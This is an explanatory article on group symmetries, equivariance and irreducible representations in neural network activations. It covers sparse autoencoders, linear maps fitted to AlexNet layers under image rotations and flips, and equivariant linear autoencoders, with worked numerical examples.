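# Group symmetries in neural network activations and equivariant sparse autoencoders

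## Groups, activations and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Rotating an image of a galaxy or a blood cell usually changes the activations, even though the object is the same. Group theory, the mathematics of symmetries such as rotations and flips and how they combine, helps describe this change. So does mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes in terms people can follow. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few parts, each of which ideally represents one recognisable property of the input. SAEs that take symmetry into account are new, and most of the evidence on them comes from one research group at the University of Amsterdam and a handful of models.

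### Groups, orbits and stabilisers

Turning a 4 by 4 pixel image clockwise by 90 degrees twice makes a half turn, and doing so four times restores the original. The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a *group* called C4. A group is a set of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a member of the set, one member does nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it (the 270-degree turn undoes the 90-degree one). Adding a left-to-right flip and its combinations with the rotations gives D4, which has eight members. The order of the steps matters in D4, unlike in C4, because a flip followed by a quarter turn gives a different picture from the quarter turn followed by the flip.

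These two groups are common in the literature on images for a practical reason. Dieleman, De Fauw and Kavukcuoglu (2016) point out in *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a square pixel grid rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees lands exactly on itself. At any other angle, software has to interpolate, which means estimating values between the original pixels. With C4 and D4, a change in the activations therefore can't be caused by blurring from interpolation.

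A group *acts* on a collection of objects when each member of the group sends every object to an object in the collection, consistently with how the members combine. C4 acts on images and on the pixels of the 4 by 4 grid, where each pixel moves through four positions before returning to its start. The *orbit* of an object is the set of all objects the group sends it to, so the 16 pixels form four orbits of four.

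Not every orbit has four members. A picture of a curve that opens upwards has four versions under C4, but a straight horizontal line through the centre has only two, because a half turn leaves it as it was. The transformations that leave an object unchanged make up its *stabiliser*. For the line these are the half turn and the rotation by zero. The orbit-stabiliser theorem ties the two counts together:

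size of orbit × size of stabiliser = size of group

This is because two transformations give the same version of the line exactly when they differ by a member of its stabiliser. The members of the group therefore fall into batches of equal size, one for each version. Mathematicians call these batches cosets, and *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers* (2023) states that each orbit is isomorphic to the set of cosets.

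| Image | Stabiliser in C4 | Versions under C4 | Stabiliser in D4 | Versions under D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter F | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Symmetrical curve | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Straight line | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Plus sign | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

### Invariance and equivariance

Let f be a function of an image x, and let gx be the image after the transformation g. The function is *invariant* if f(gx) = f(x) for every g and every x. Average brightness is an example. The function is *equivariant* if f(gx) can be computed from f(x) by a rule that may depend on g but not on x. Invariance is the special case in which the rule leaves f(x) unchanged.

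Many functions are neither invariant nor equivariant, because their value before a transformation doesn't contain enough information to determine their value after it. For example, let f be the brightness of the top half of the image. A clockwise quarter turn moves the left half to the top. The new value of f is therefore the brightness of the old left half, which the brightness of the old top half doesn't determine. A function that records the brightness of all four halves (top, right, bottom, left) is equivariant, because a quarter turn shifts the four numbers cyclically by one place.

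Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016) stress in *Harmonic Networks* that when an image is rotated, its features generally transform in a different way, and that equivariance only requires each rotation of the image to have a corresponding transformation of the features. They also explain why a designer might not want invariance at every layer. If a detector for butterfly wings gives the same output at every angle, it discards the wings' pose, so the network would accept a butterfly with its wings twisted into an impossible position.

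Molecules illustrate both properties. When a molecule rotates, a carbon atom is still a carbon atom, so a model that predicts atom types should be invariant. The force on each atom is a vector that rotates with the molecule, so a model that predicts forces should be equivariant. Rotating the molecule by a 3 by 3 matrix should multiply each predicted force by the same matrix. Weiler and Cesa (2019) make the same distinction for quantities on a plane in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*. When the plane rotates, temperatures only change position, but vectors such as image gradients also change direction.

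### Group representations

The rule in the molecule example was a matrix, as it is in the rest of the subject. A *group representation* assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each member g of a group, so that composing transformations corresponds to multiplying their matrices: ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). (In machine learning, "representation" often means a network's activations instead.) *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the size of the matrices need not depend on the size of the group, so C4 can act through 2 by 2 matrices or through matrices as large as a network's layer requires.

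Here is one in numbers. Suppose a network has four edge detectors that are rotated copies of one another. They measure how much edge in the image faces up, right, down and left, each summed over the whole picture. Image networks do learn such sets by themselves: Dieleman and colleagues remark that they often end up with copies of one filter in several orientations. Say the outputs for some image are (5, 1, 0, 2). After a clockwise quarter turn the edges that faced up face right, those that faced left face up, and the outputs are (2, 5, 1, 0). For every image, the matrix that performs this shift is

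```
        0  0  0  1
P   =   1  0  0  0
        0  1  0  0
        0  0  1  0
```

P² is the matrix for a 180-degree rotation, P³ is the matrix for a 270-degree rotation, and P⁴ is the identity matrix, just as four quarter turns restore the image.

P mixes all four outputs, but a better choice of coordinates untangles it. Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, carry out the calculation for pixels, where each orbit of four pixels undergoes the same cyclic shift. The polynomial that determines the behaviour of P is X⁴ − 1, which factors into (X − 1)(X + 1)(X² + 1), and each factor corresponds to a part of the space:

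- The direction (1, 1, 1, 1) stays as it is. This is the invariant part, and it measures the total amount of edge.
- The direction (1, −1, 1, −1) turns into its own negative. It measures how far the up and down edges outweigh the sideways ones, a comparison that a quarter turn reverses.
- The directions (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) span a plane. P sends the first to the second and the second to minus the first, which is a 90-degree rotation of that plane.

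In these coordinates, the outputs (5, 1, 0, 2) become 2 for the invariant part, 0.5 for the sign-changing part and the pair (2.5, −0.5) for the plane. The outputs after the turn, (2, 5, 1, 0), become 2, −0.5 and (0.5, 2.5). The turn leaves the first number unchanged, flips the sign of the second and rotates the pair by 90 degrees without changing its length.

None of the three parts can be split further using real numbers, so each is an *irreducible representation*. Weiler and Cesa state the general result that every representation of a finite group breaks up, after a change of coordinates, into independent irreducible blocks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) lists all the real irreducible representations for the group of n equal rotations. These are the invariant one, the sign-changing one if n is even, and rotations of a plane by k times the basic angle, for each whole number k strictly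 between 0 and n/2. When n = 4, only k = 1 qualifies. So C4 has exactly the three kinds of block found above, and any matrix that represents the quarter turn, whatever its size, is made up of ones, minus ones and quarter-turn rotations of a plane after a suitable change of coordinates.

The minus one is easier to understand with continuous rotations. Worrall and colleagues build filters whose response turns by mθ when the image turns by an angle θ, where m is a whole number. With m = 0 the response is invariant, and with m = 1 it turns by the same angle as the image. With m = 2 it turns twice as far, so a quarter turn of the image rotates the response by 180 degrees and reverses its sign. A quantity behaves this way if it depends on the tilt of a line but not on which end of the line is which.

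A line looks the same after a half turn, so its stabiliser contains the half turn. Four line detectors spaced a quarter turn apart would therefore produce each output twice, and two detectors are enough. A quarter turn swaps the outputs of these two, and the 2 by 2 swap matrix has an invariant part and a sign-changing part but no rotating plane. Weiler and Cesa tested such reduced sets of channels on handwritten digits. A network that combined reduced sets for lines and crosses with full sets did slightly better than a network with the same number of parameters and only full sets. They warn that reduced sets can do serious harm when the data lack the assumed symmetry.

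### Activations as sums of features

The four detectors were an invented example whose equivariance anyone can check by hand. In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the matrix in advance. Researchers who suspect that one exists have to learn it from examples, as a *transformation matrix* M that predicts the rotated image's activations from the original's. They also don't know what each individual activation represents.

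The activations at one layer for an input x form a vector ψ(x) of m numbers, one for each *neuron*. Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties of the input. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, usually as a direction in the space of activations. However, neurons can respond to several features without superposition. For example, if two features lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap.

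The *linear representation hypothesis* turns this picture into a formula. In the form that Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, give it,

ψ(x) = z₁(x)D₁ + z₂(x)D₂ + … + z_C(x)D_C

where each D is the direction of one feature and each z, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature in the input x. The number of features C can far exceed m, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) puts the proportions in order: far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

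When features outnumber dimensions, sparsity keeps the interference between features manageable. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 3, then projecting the activation vector onto the three directions gives 3, −1.5 and −1.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference and leaves the correct values, 3, 0 and 0. But if all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel and the activation vector is zero. An input with none of the features also gives zero, so no method can distinguish the two inputs from their activation vectors.

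It is still an open question whether every feature is a single direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from the premise that some features span several dimensions. The rotating plane of the edge detectors would be a natural candidate, because it takes two numbers to record which way an edge faces.

If a matrix maps ψ(x) to the activations of the rotated image, it also maps each direction D to some other direction. Unless the network is invariant, "there is a curve in the picture" may then occupy four directions under C4, and "there is a line" may occupy two. Erdogan and Lucic designed their equivariant SAEs to avoid learning each of these directions separately.

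### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is designed to recover the strengths and the directions using only a large collection of activation vectors. Its *encoder* computes a code z = σ(Uψ(x) + b), where U is a learned matrix, b is a learned list of offsets and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as a ReLU. Its *decoder* rebuilds the activations as Dz + c, a weighted sum of the columns of a second learned matrix D, plus a constant. The columns of D form the *dictionary*. Each coordinate of z is a *latent*, which measures how strongly its dictionary direction is present. In the example with three directions, an encoder that computes the component of the activation vector along each direction and then applies the ReLU works well for inputs with one active feature.

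Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the *reconstruction loss*, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. It must also force the code to be sparse. The dictionary usually has many more columns than the activations have dimensions, so the same vector can be rebuilt in countless ways, most of which use many latents at once.

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the latents to the loss. This pushes most latents to zero but also shrinks the useful ones. For example, if a single feature has strength 3 along a direction of length one and λ is 0.4, the SAE minimises (3 − z)² + 0.4z, and the best z is 2.8 instead of 3. TopK avoids this shrinkage by keeping the k largest latents for each input and setting the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly. With either method, some latents may stop firing altogether. Shi and colleagues report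 that as many as 90% of the latents can die this way in very wide TopK SAEs. A better starting point and an extra loss term for the dead latents reduced the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4's activations.

A latent doesn't necessarily correspond to a feature of the network. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so an SAE with 16 million latents is no evidence that the network has 16 million features. A good evaluation score is also weak evidence by itself that an SAE has found the network's features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

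### Probes and scores

For that reason, researchers also test whether the latents are useful. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a known property, such as cell type, from activations, latents or reconstructions. Probing studies often report the *F1 score*, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct and recall is the share of true cases it finds. A probe that finds 8 of 10 squares but also labels 8 other shapes as squares has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of about 0.62.

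The usual score for numerical predictions is *R-squared*, which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values. Perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

A low linear probe score does not prove that the information is missing. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two independent features, each present 5% of the time, share a single neuron, one pushing it up and the other down. A probe with a ReLU recovers each feature with an R-squared of about 0.95, but the best linear probe gets 0.5, however rare the features are. A high score also does not prove that the network uses the information, since many properties are linearly readable even from networks with random weights.

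A high R-squared can overstate how well a transformation matrix M predicts the effect of rotating an image. If a layer is nearly invariant, its activations barely change when the image rotates, so predicting no change already gives an R-squared close to 1. The R-squared of that prediction, where M is the identity matrix I, is the *identity baseline*. A learned matrix should be judged by how much it improves on this baseline.

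## Fitting a linear map between the activations of an image and its rotated copy, 2014 to 2015

Suppose a network gives an image x the activations ψ(x) and its rotated copy gx the activations ψ(gx). There may be no fixed matrix, or even any rule, that turns ψ(x) into ψ(gx). In 2014 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, computer vision researchers at Oxford, fitted such matrices to the layers of a deep network and tested how well they worked. Others, including Erdogan and Lucic, have since used the same mathematics to fit matrices to newer networks.

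### When a map exists

A rule from ψ(x) to ψ(gx) exists exactly when images with equal activations still have equal activations after the transformation. If two images had the same activation vector but their rotated copies did not, the rule would have to map one input to two outputs. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, give the example of a network that detects faces. It may give photographs of two different faces the same vector, which records only that a face is present. If the network is equivariant, it must also give the two rotated photographs equal vectors.

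In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) ran all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels through Sobel-X, an edge filter that measures how brightness changes from left to right. They coarsened the outputs and scored how fully an image's outputs and its rotated copy's outputs determine each other, with 1 meaning completely. A half turn scored 1 because it only rearranges the outputs and reverses their signs. A quarter turn scored 0.195 because the new outputs depend on how brightness changes from top to bottom, which Sobel-X doesn't measure. The Laplacian, an edge filter that treats all four directions alike, scored 1 at every angle.

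If a layer never gives two images the same activations, there is always a rule that turns an image's activations into those of its rotated copy: recover the image from its activations, rotate it and run the network again. *Transformation Coding* (Shakerinava, Mondal and Rayanbakhsh, 2022) uses this rule to prove that every such layer is equivariant to every group of transformations, and concludes that equivariance on its own is a very weak requirement. The rule can be highly nonlinear, since it contains the whole network and its inverse, so we learn little about how the network organises its activations from knowing that a rule exists. We learn much more if the rule is simple and works for every image.

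The discussion so far concerns rotating an image in its own plane. Cohen and Welling (2014) explain in *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* that rotating the photographed object is different. When a car turns around, it shows a side that wasn't in the first photograph, so not even the pixels of the first photograph determine those of the second.

### When the map is a matrix

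Let the columns of a matrix X be the activation vectors of a set of images, and let the columns of Y be the activation vectors of their rotated copies, in the same order. In *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, a work on the analysis of fluid flows, Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013) state that a matrix M with MX = Y exists if and only if every list of coefficients c with Xc = 0 also satisfies Yc = 0. This means that every linear relation among the original activations must also hold among the activations of the rotated copies. For example, if one image's activation vector is the sum of two others', the same must be true of the vectors for their rotated copies. Tu and colleagues call this property linear consistency and note that data from a nonlinear process can have it too.

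A map between the activations of an image and its transformed copy can exist without being linear. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and an image whose left half has brightness a and right half has brightness b produces the activations (a, b²). Flipping the image left to right changes them to (b, a²). Brightness is never negative, so b is the square root of b², and the original activations determine the flipped ones. An image with a = 1 and b = 1 has activations (1, 1) both before and after the flip. A matrix that maps (1, 1) to itself must also map (4, 4) to itself, but an image with a = 4 and b = 2 has activations (4, 4) before the flip and (2, 16) after it, so no matrix works for both images.

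Schlesinger and colleagues say that squares of this kind are common in real networks, and they measured how much the squares worsen a linear fit. They took outputs that transform linearly and added a block of squared combinations, chosen so that no information was lost. The activations before and after a rotation still determined each other completely, but the fitted linear maps left residuals near 0.7, compared with zero for a perfect fit. A layer can therefore be equivariant even when a linear map fits its activations poorly.

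A perfect fit can also mislead. If the columns of X are linearly independent, no nonzero c gives Xc = 0, so the condition holds whatever Y contains. This is usually the case when there are fewer images than activations in the layer. Some matrix then fits the training images exactly, even if the network's responses to rotation follow no pattern, so the map can be tested only on held-out images.

Many researchers also allow a constant offset and fit an *affine* map, ψ(gx) ≈ Mψ(x) + b. This amounts to adding a neuron that always outputs 1. It relaxes the condition slightly, because only linear relations whose coefficients add up to zero must still hold after the transformation.

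### Least squares, powers and eigenvalues

The standard estimate of M minimises the total squared error between MX and Y. Its formula is

M = YX⁺

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. If the rows of X are linearly independent, X⁺ equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. As Tu and colleagues note, when several matrices fit the data exactly, this formula picks the one with the smallest sum of squared entries.

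Now suppose that the transformation g returns every image to its start after n steps, as a quarter turn does after four. Suppose also that the data contain the whole orbit of every image and that the fit is exact. Then Mψ(x) = ψ(gx), and applying M again gives M²ψ(x) = ψ(g²x). After n steps,

Mⁿψ(x) = ψ(gⁿx) = ψ(x)

so Mⁿ acts as the identity on every activation vector in the data, and therefore on all their linear combinations, which make up their *span*. The assumption about whole orbits matters. A matrix fitted only to upright images and their quarter turns has never met a pair that runs from 90 to 180 degrees, so nothing forces its square to be right. In *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations*, Cohen and Welling describe what goes wrong if matrices fail to compose: two half turns about the same axis might not restore the original.

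The powers also settle the eigenvalues. If v is a nonzero vector in the span and Mv = λv, then v = Mⁿv = λⁿv, so λⁿ = 1. The eigenvalues on the span are therefore *roots of unity*, the complex numbers whose nth power is 1. For the quarter turn these are 1, −1, i and −i. They match the three irreducible parts of C4: 1 goes with the invariant part, −1 with the sign-changing part and each pair of i and −i with a rotating plane. A list of eigenvalues thus counts how many dimensions of each irreducible kind a layer has. (Outside the span the least-squares formula adds only zeros.)

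To isolate the invariant part, average the powers:

Π = (M + M² + … + Mⁿ) / n

Every power acts as the identity on an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and so does the average Π. If the eigenvalue λ is any other root of unity, then λ + λ² + … + λⁿ = 0, so Π removes that component. Multiplying ψ(x) by Π therefore gives the average activations over the orbit of x from only one version of the image.

For a case in numbers, take a layer with three neurons whose activations for one image at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Each vector should lead to the next and the last to the first. The vectors span all three dimensions, and the least-squares formula gives

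```
        0 −1  2
M   =   1  0  0
        0  0  1
```

Multiplying (2, 1, 1) by M gives (1, 2, 1), and three more multiplications return it to (2, 1, 1). The eigenvalues are 1, i and −i, so this layer has one invariant dimension, one rotating plane and no part that changes sign. Each row of Π is (0, 0, 1), so Π sends all four vectors to their mean, (1, 1, 1). The fit has an R-squared of 1. The identity baseline has an R-squared of −1 because each vector is farther from the next one than from the mean.

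With only the pair (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1) as data, the formula still fits perfectly, but the resulting matrix sends (1, 2, 1) to about (0.83, 1.67, 0.83) instead of (0, 1, 1). Fits to real networks also have errors, which compound when the map is applied repeatedly. If an eigenvalue is 0.9i instead of i, four predicted quarter turns shrink that component to 66% of its original size.

### Linear models of rotated pixels

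Researchers learned matrices for image transformations from pixels well before they looked for such matrices inside deep networks. Apart from edge and interpolation effects, a matrix that rotates an image's pixels must exist, because rotating the sum of two images gives the sum of the rotated images. The difficulty was learning the transformation from pairs of images without knowing the angle between them.

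In *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups*, Cohen and Welling (2014) trace this work to Rao and Ruderman (1999). The early methods could handle only extremely small transformations. In *An unsupervised algorithm for learning Lie group transformations*, Sohl-Dickstein, Wang and Olshausen (2010) overcame this limit by blurring the space of transformations, which kept the search for the right one from getting stuck. They wrote each operator in terms of its eigenvectors to reduce computation. After training on natural video, their operators described the changes between frames better than the standard model, in which image patches shift rigidly.

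Cohen and Welling's own model predicts the second patch of a pair from the first patch x as WR(s)Wᵀx. W is a learned change of coordinates, and R(s) consists of 2 by 2 blocks. When the image rotates by an angle s, each block rotates a plane by ωs. The frequency ω of each block must be a whole number so that a full turn restores the patch. These blocks are the irreducible representations of continuous rotation. The Fourier transform is the special case in which the signal is a one-dimensional list of numbers and the transformation is a cyclic shift.

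Cohen and Welling trained the model on 250,000 patches of random noise, each 16 by 16 pixels and paired with a copy rotated by a random angle. The model recovered 100 clean filters with frequencies from −11 to 12, though it wrongly assigned a frequency of zero to a few of them. They then tested it on randomly rotated handwritten digits. The classifier gave each test digit the label of the nearest of 60,000 training digits, measuring distance between whole orbits under the learned rotations. It was about as accurate as a classifier that compared raw pixels on unrotated digits.

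Later in 2014, the same two researchers argued in *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* that a good visual code should transform linearly when the scene moves. They considered it extremely complicated to analyze mathematically how a deep network's hidden layer behaves under such motions, and proposed building the property in instead. They also proved that if an image appears equally often at every orientation, its coordinates in the irreducible parts are uncorrelated with one another. Real photographs meet this condition only approximately, since upright faces are more common than upside-down ones.

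### Sparse maps for hand-designed features

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, fitted affine maps to existing feature extractors. They started with the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed method that divides an image into cells and counts the edges in each direction within each cell. For some transformations of the image, the exact map can be derived from theory. A flip or a half turn only rearranges the cells and the directions within them, so the map is a permutation matrix. For quarter turns this holds only approximately, because most versions of HOG sort edges into nine directions.

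They fitted the maps on 1,000 photographs and tested them on another 1,000, predicting a 5 by 5 array of cells from a 9 by 9 array so that rotated content would not fall outside the frame. Plain least squares overfitted badly. The matrix had about a million entries, with some 2,500 coefficients in each row and only 1,000 examples to fit them, so it could match the training data exactly without capturing the effect of the rotation. *Ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on the sum of squared entries, did much better but still failed to recover the exact permutation for the half turn. The penalty shrinks coefficients without making them zero, so it tends to spread a prediction over many correlated inputs, while each output of a permutation depends on only one input.

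The best method was *forward selection*, which adds inputs one at a time and stops at a fixed number per output. With five inputs per output, only 0.2% of the entries were nonzero. The error was zero for the half turn and small at all other angles.

After a rotation, the content of each cell comes from a known position in the original. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore let each output depend only on a small neighbourhood of that position. With neighbourhoods of at most 3 by 3 cells, plain least squares and ridge regression performed nearly as well as forward selection. The restriction also cut the time to learn a map on a 9 by 9 array from 281 seconds to 13.

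Lenc and Vedaldi tested the learned maps on a classifier for cat and dog faces. They rotated the test images by up to 180 degrees and used the maps to correct the HOG features. The classifier was then almost as accurate at every angle as on upright images, whereas without the correction it failed quickly as the rotation increased.

### Maps inside AlexNet

The study's deep network was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five *convolutional* layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and produces one grid of outputs, called a *channel*, for each filter. AlexNet is now of historical interest. Its top-ranked category was wrong for 43% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. ResNet-50, from 2015, reduced this *top-1 error* to about 25%.

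Learning M as a full matrix was impractical. The fifth convolutional layer, Conv5, outputs 256 channels on a 13 by 13 grid, or 43,264 numbers, so M would have about 1.9 billion entries. Lenc and Vedaldi instead used a *transformation layer*, which first moves each grid position to where the rotation takes it, without changing the channels. It then mixes the channels by applying the same set of small linear filters at every position. With 3 by 3 filters, this takes about 590,000 weights. The filters can be shared across the grid because a rotation turns the content by the same angle everywhere in the image.

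Both steps are necessary. After the outputs of a vertical-edge channel are moved to their rotated positions, they must also be moved to another channel, as with the four edge detectors. Cohen and Welling later showed in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that if an ordinary convolutional network learns rotated copies of a filter, the stack of their channels is equivariant even though no single channel is. A quarter turn of the image then only permutes the positions and channels of the activations.

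Lenc and Vedaldi trained the maps by minimising either the *reconstruction error*, which is the squared difference between predicted and actual activations, or a task-based loss, which is the network's classification error. For the task-based loss, they fed AlexNet a transformed photograph, applied the map at one layer to undo the transformation, and passed the result through the remaining layers, whose weights stayed fixed. They then adjusted the map to reduce the classification error.

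The table below shows the results with the task-based loss, measured as top-1 error on transformed photographs. The last two columns give the share of channels that Lenc and Vedaldi judged invariant.

| Where the map acts | Error, 90° rotation | Error, vertical flip | Error, horizontal flip | Channels invariant to horizontal flip | Channels invariant to 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.44 | – | – |
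| Conv1 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 54.2% | 43.8% |
| Conv2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 51.2% | 10.5% |
| Conv3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 62.0% | 31.3% |
| Conv4 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 89.3% | 26.3% |
| Conv5 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 99.6% | 21.9% |

Rotating the images by 90 degrees raised the network's error from 0.43 to 0.75. A linear map fitted at Conv1 reversed nearly all of this increase, and one fitted at Conv5 reversed about two thirds of it. Lenc and Vedaldi attribute the smaller recovery at Conv5 to the more specialised information in deeper layers, which may not transform perfectly under changes absent from the training data.

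Horizontal flips hardly changed AlexNet's error, so there was almost no added error for a map to correct. These nearly constant errors also serve as a control. The transformation layer adds trainable filters, which might have improved the classifier whether or not the activations were equivariant, but the error on flipped photographs never fell below the original 0.43.

To count invariant channels, Lenc and Vedaldi looked for channels that the map predicted mostly from themselves. They replaced those channels' rows in the map with rows of a scaled identity matrix, replacing as many as they could before classification became more than 5% worse. At Conv5, 255 of the 256 channels counted as invariant to horizontal flips, but only 56 to quarter turns. Mirrored photographs look like ordinary ones, while sideways photographs are rare, so training would favor invariance only to the flip.

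Lenc and Vedaldi say that learned maps for shrinking the image, like those for horizontal flips, are no better than leaving the features unchanged, but in their figures the maps for shrinking cut the error from 0.61 to between 0.45 and 0.50. At Conv5, 98.4% of the channels were invariant to this rescaling, so most of the gain there probably came from moving the outputs to new positions, with little mixing of channels.

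### Reconstruction, classification and the ReLU

For vertical flips, forward selection on the reconstruction error worked well up to Conv2 and needed fewer examples than the task-based method. From Conv3 on, it reached a clearly lower reconstruction error than the task-based method, but its classification error was much higher. The squared reconstruction error weights every activation equally, but the later layers may depend heavily on directions that contribute little to it.

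A map can reconstruct the activations accurately but miss what the network uses, or give good classification results without reproducing the activations. The AlexNet errors in the table therefore show that a linear map can restore most of what the later layers need, which is weaker than ψ(gx) = Mψ(x). The reconstruction scores don't establish the stronger claim either, because Lenc and Vedaldi compared them with the distance of the activations from zero and not with the identity baseline. *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015), a study of features under camera movement, follows their fitting procedure but divides the map's error by the distance between the two activation vectors. With this score, perfect equivariance gives 0 and a map no better than the identity gives about 1.

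Lenc and Vedaldi used the activations right after the linear filters, before the ReLU. They found maps harder to learn after the ReLU, and attributed this to the activations there never being negative. The existence condition suggests a further reason. Suppose a neuron's value changes sign under a half turn, as with Sobel-X. The ReLU turns the values −2 and −5 both into 0, but after the half turn they are 2 and 5, and no map can send 0 to both. If the layer also has a neuron with the opposite sign, the half turn swaps the two neurons' values, so a map still exists after the ReLU. More generally, Cohen and Welling show that functions applied to each activation separately preserve equivariance when the transformation only rearranges the activations.

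In a journal version of the study, Lenc and Vedaldi (2018) computed the squared error after the ReLU while still applying the map before it, since exact negative values should not matter to later layers. This did slightly better than forward selection, possibly because it used more training data, and slightly worse than the task-based loss. Neither version of the squared error strongly predicted classification performance. Lenc and Vedaldi also repeated the task-based tests on two newer classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The early layers of all three networks were easy to transform, but the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 were harder. ResNet-50's deep layers were easier to transform than those of the other two networks, which Lenc and Vedaldi attributed to ResNet-50 preserving spatial detail deeper into the network.

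The maps also saved computation. To estimate the angle of a cat's head, a program can rotate the image to every candidate angle and recompute the features each time, or compute the features once and apply a learned map for each angle. The second approach was 9 to 22 times faster. Its average error was lower than the first approach's with Conv3 features (11.6 degrees compared with 13.3) but higher with Conv5 features (13.4 compared with 10.1). Lenc and Vedaldi had learned the maps from general photographs without cats, so the maps worked on a kind of image they had not been trained on.

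### Two readings of the evidence

In 2016 Cohen and Welling cited these experiments as evidence that AlexNet "spontaneously learns" equivariance to flips, scaling and rotation, though that description fits the early layers best. They took the finding as support for building equivariance into networks.

Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, reached a seemingly opposite result. They took an image and a transformed copy and generated the sequence of images between them whose activations followed the shortest path. If the transformation followed a straight line in the network's activations, this sequence would show the object gradually rotating, shifting or changing size. The sequences generated from a leading image classifier did not show this for any of the three transformations.

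However, a transformation can fail this test even when a matrix describes it perfectly. For example, a matrix can rotate an image's raw pixels, but the shortest path in pixel space from the image to its rotated copy is a straight line, along which one picture fades into the other without turning. A matrix can also move activations around a circle, which is not the shortest path between two points on it. Hénaff and Simoncelli's finding is therefore evidence against the classifier turning rotation into straight-line motion, but it leaves open whether a matrix maps the activations of an image to those of its rotated copy.

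## Autoencoders and sparse codes with symmetry built in, 2011 to 2023

Lenc and Vedaldi fitted their matrices to networks that others had already trained. Designers can instead fix the matrices first and allow only weights that make the activations transform exactly by those matrices. In an autoencoder, this constraint limits what the code can store and which sparsity rules it can use.

### Linear autoencoders

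A linear autoencoder multiplies its input by one matrix to get a code of r numbers, then multiplies the code by a second matrix to rebuild the input. The product M of the two matrices therefore has rank at most r. *Geometry of Linear Neural Networks* (Kohn, Sattelberger and Shahverdi, 2023) derives the further limits on M when the input is a picture of p by p pixels and M must respect quarter turns.

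If M is invariant, all four versions of a picture give the same output. Rotating the picture permutes the four pixels of an orbit, so their columns in M must be equal. The rank of M is therefore at most the number of orbits, which is p²/4 rounded up. A 28 by 28 picture has 784 pixels but only 196 orbits, so a code with more than 196 numbers brings no benefit.

This code depends only on the sum of the pixels in each orbit, which is the same for an upright digit and a sideways one. If all four orientations are equally common, the output with the smallest squared error is the average of the digit's four orientations.

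An equivariant M keeps more, because it only has to turn the output when the input turns. This means MP = PM, where P is the matrix that turns the pixels. The identity matrix satisfies this condition, so equivariance by itself doesn't force any loss. A narrow code, however, can't hold everything. The nine dimensions of a 3 by 3 picture split under C4 into three invariant dimensions, two that change sign and two rotating planes. A code of three numbers could hold the three invariant dimensions, or one invariant dimension and one plane, or any of three other combinations. Kohn and colleagues prove that no single equivariant linear network covers all five combinations, so the designer has to pick one before training.

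### Schur's lemma

These combinations stay separate because of *Schur's lemma*. An equivariant linear map between two irreducible parts is either zero or invertible, and it can be invertible only if the parts are of the same type.

The proof for C4 starts with the weights W of an equivariant layer, which satisfy PW = WP, where P represents the quarter turn.

- If v is invariant, then P(Wv) = W(Pv) = Wv, so Wv is invariant too.
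- If v changes sign, then P(Wv) = W(Pv) = −Wv, so Wv also changes sign.
- If v lies in a rotating plane, two quarter turns reverse it. Then P²(Wv) = −Wv, which holds only for vectors in rotating planes.

W can multiply a single invariant dimension by any number, and likewise a single sign-changing one. Within a plane it must commute with the quarter turn, which leaves only matrices of the form

```
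a  −b
b   a
```

These scale the plane and rotate it. For the four edge detectors, W therefore has four free numbers (one, one and two) instead of 16. In the detectors' original coordinates, each row of W has the same four weights, shifted one place from the row above.

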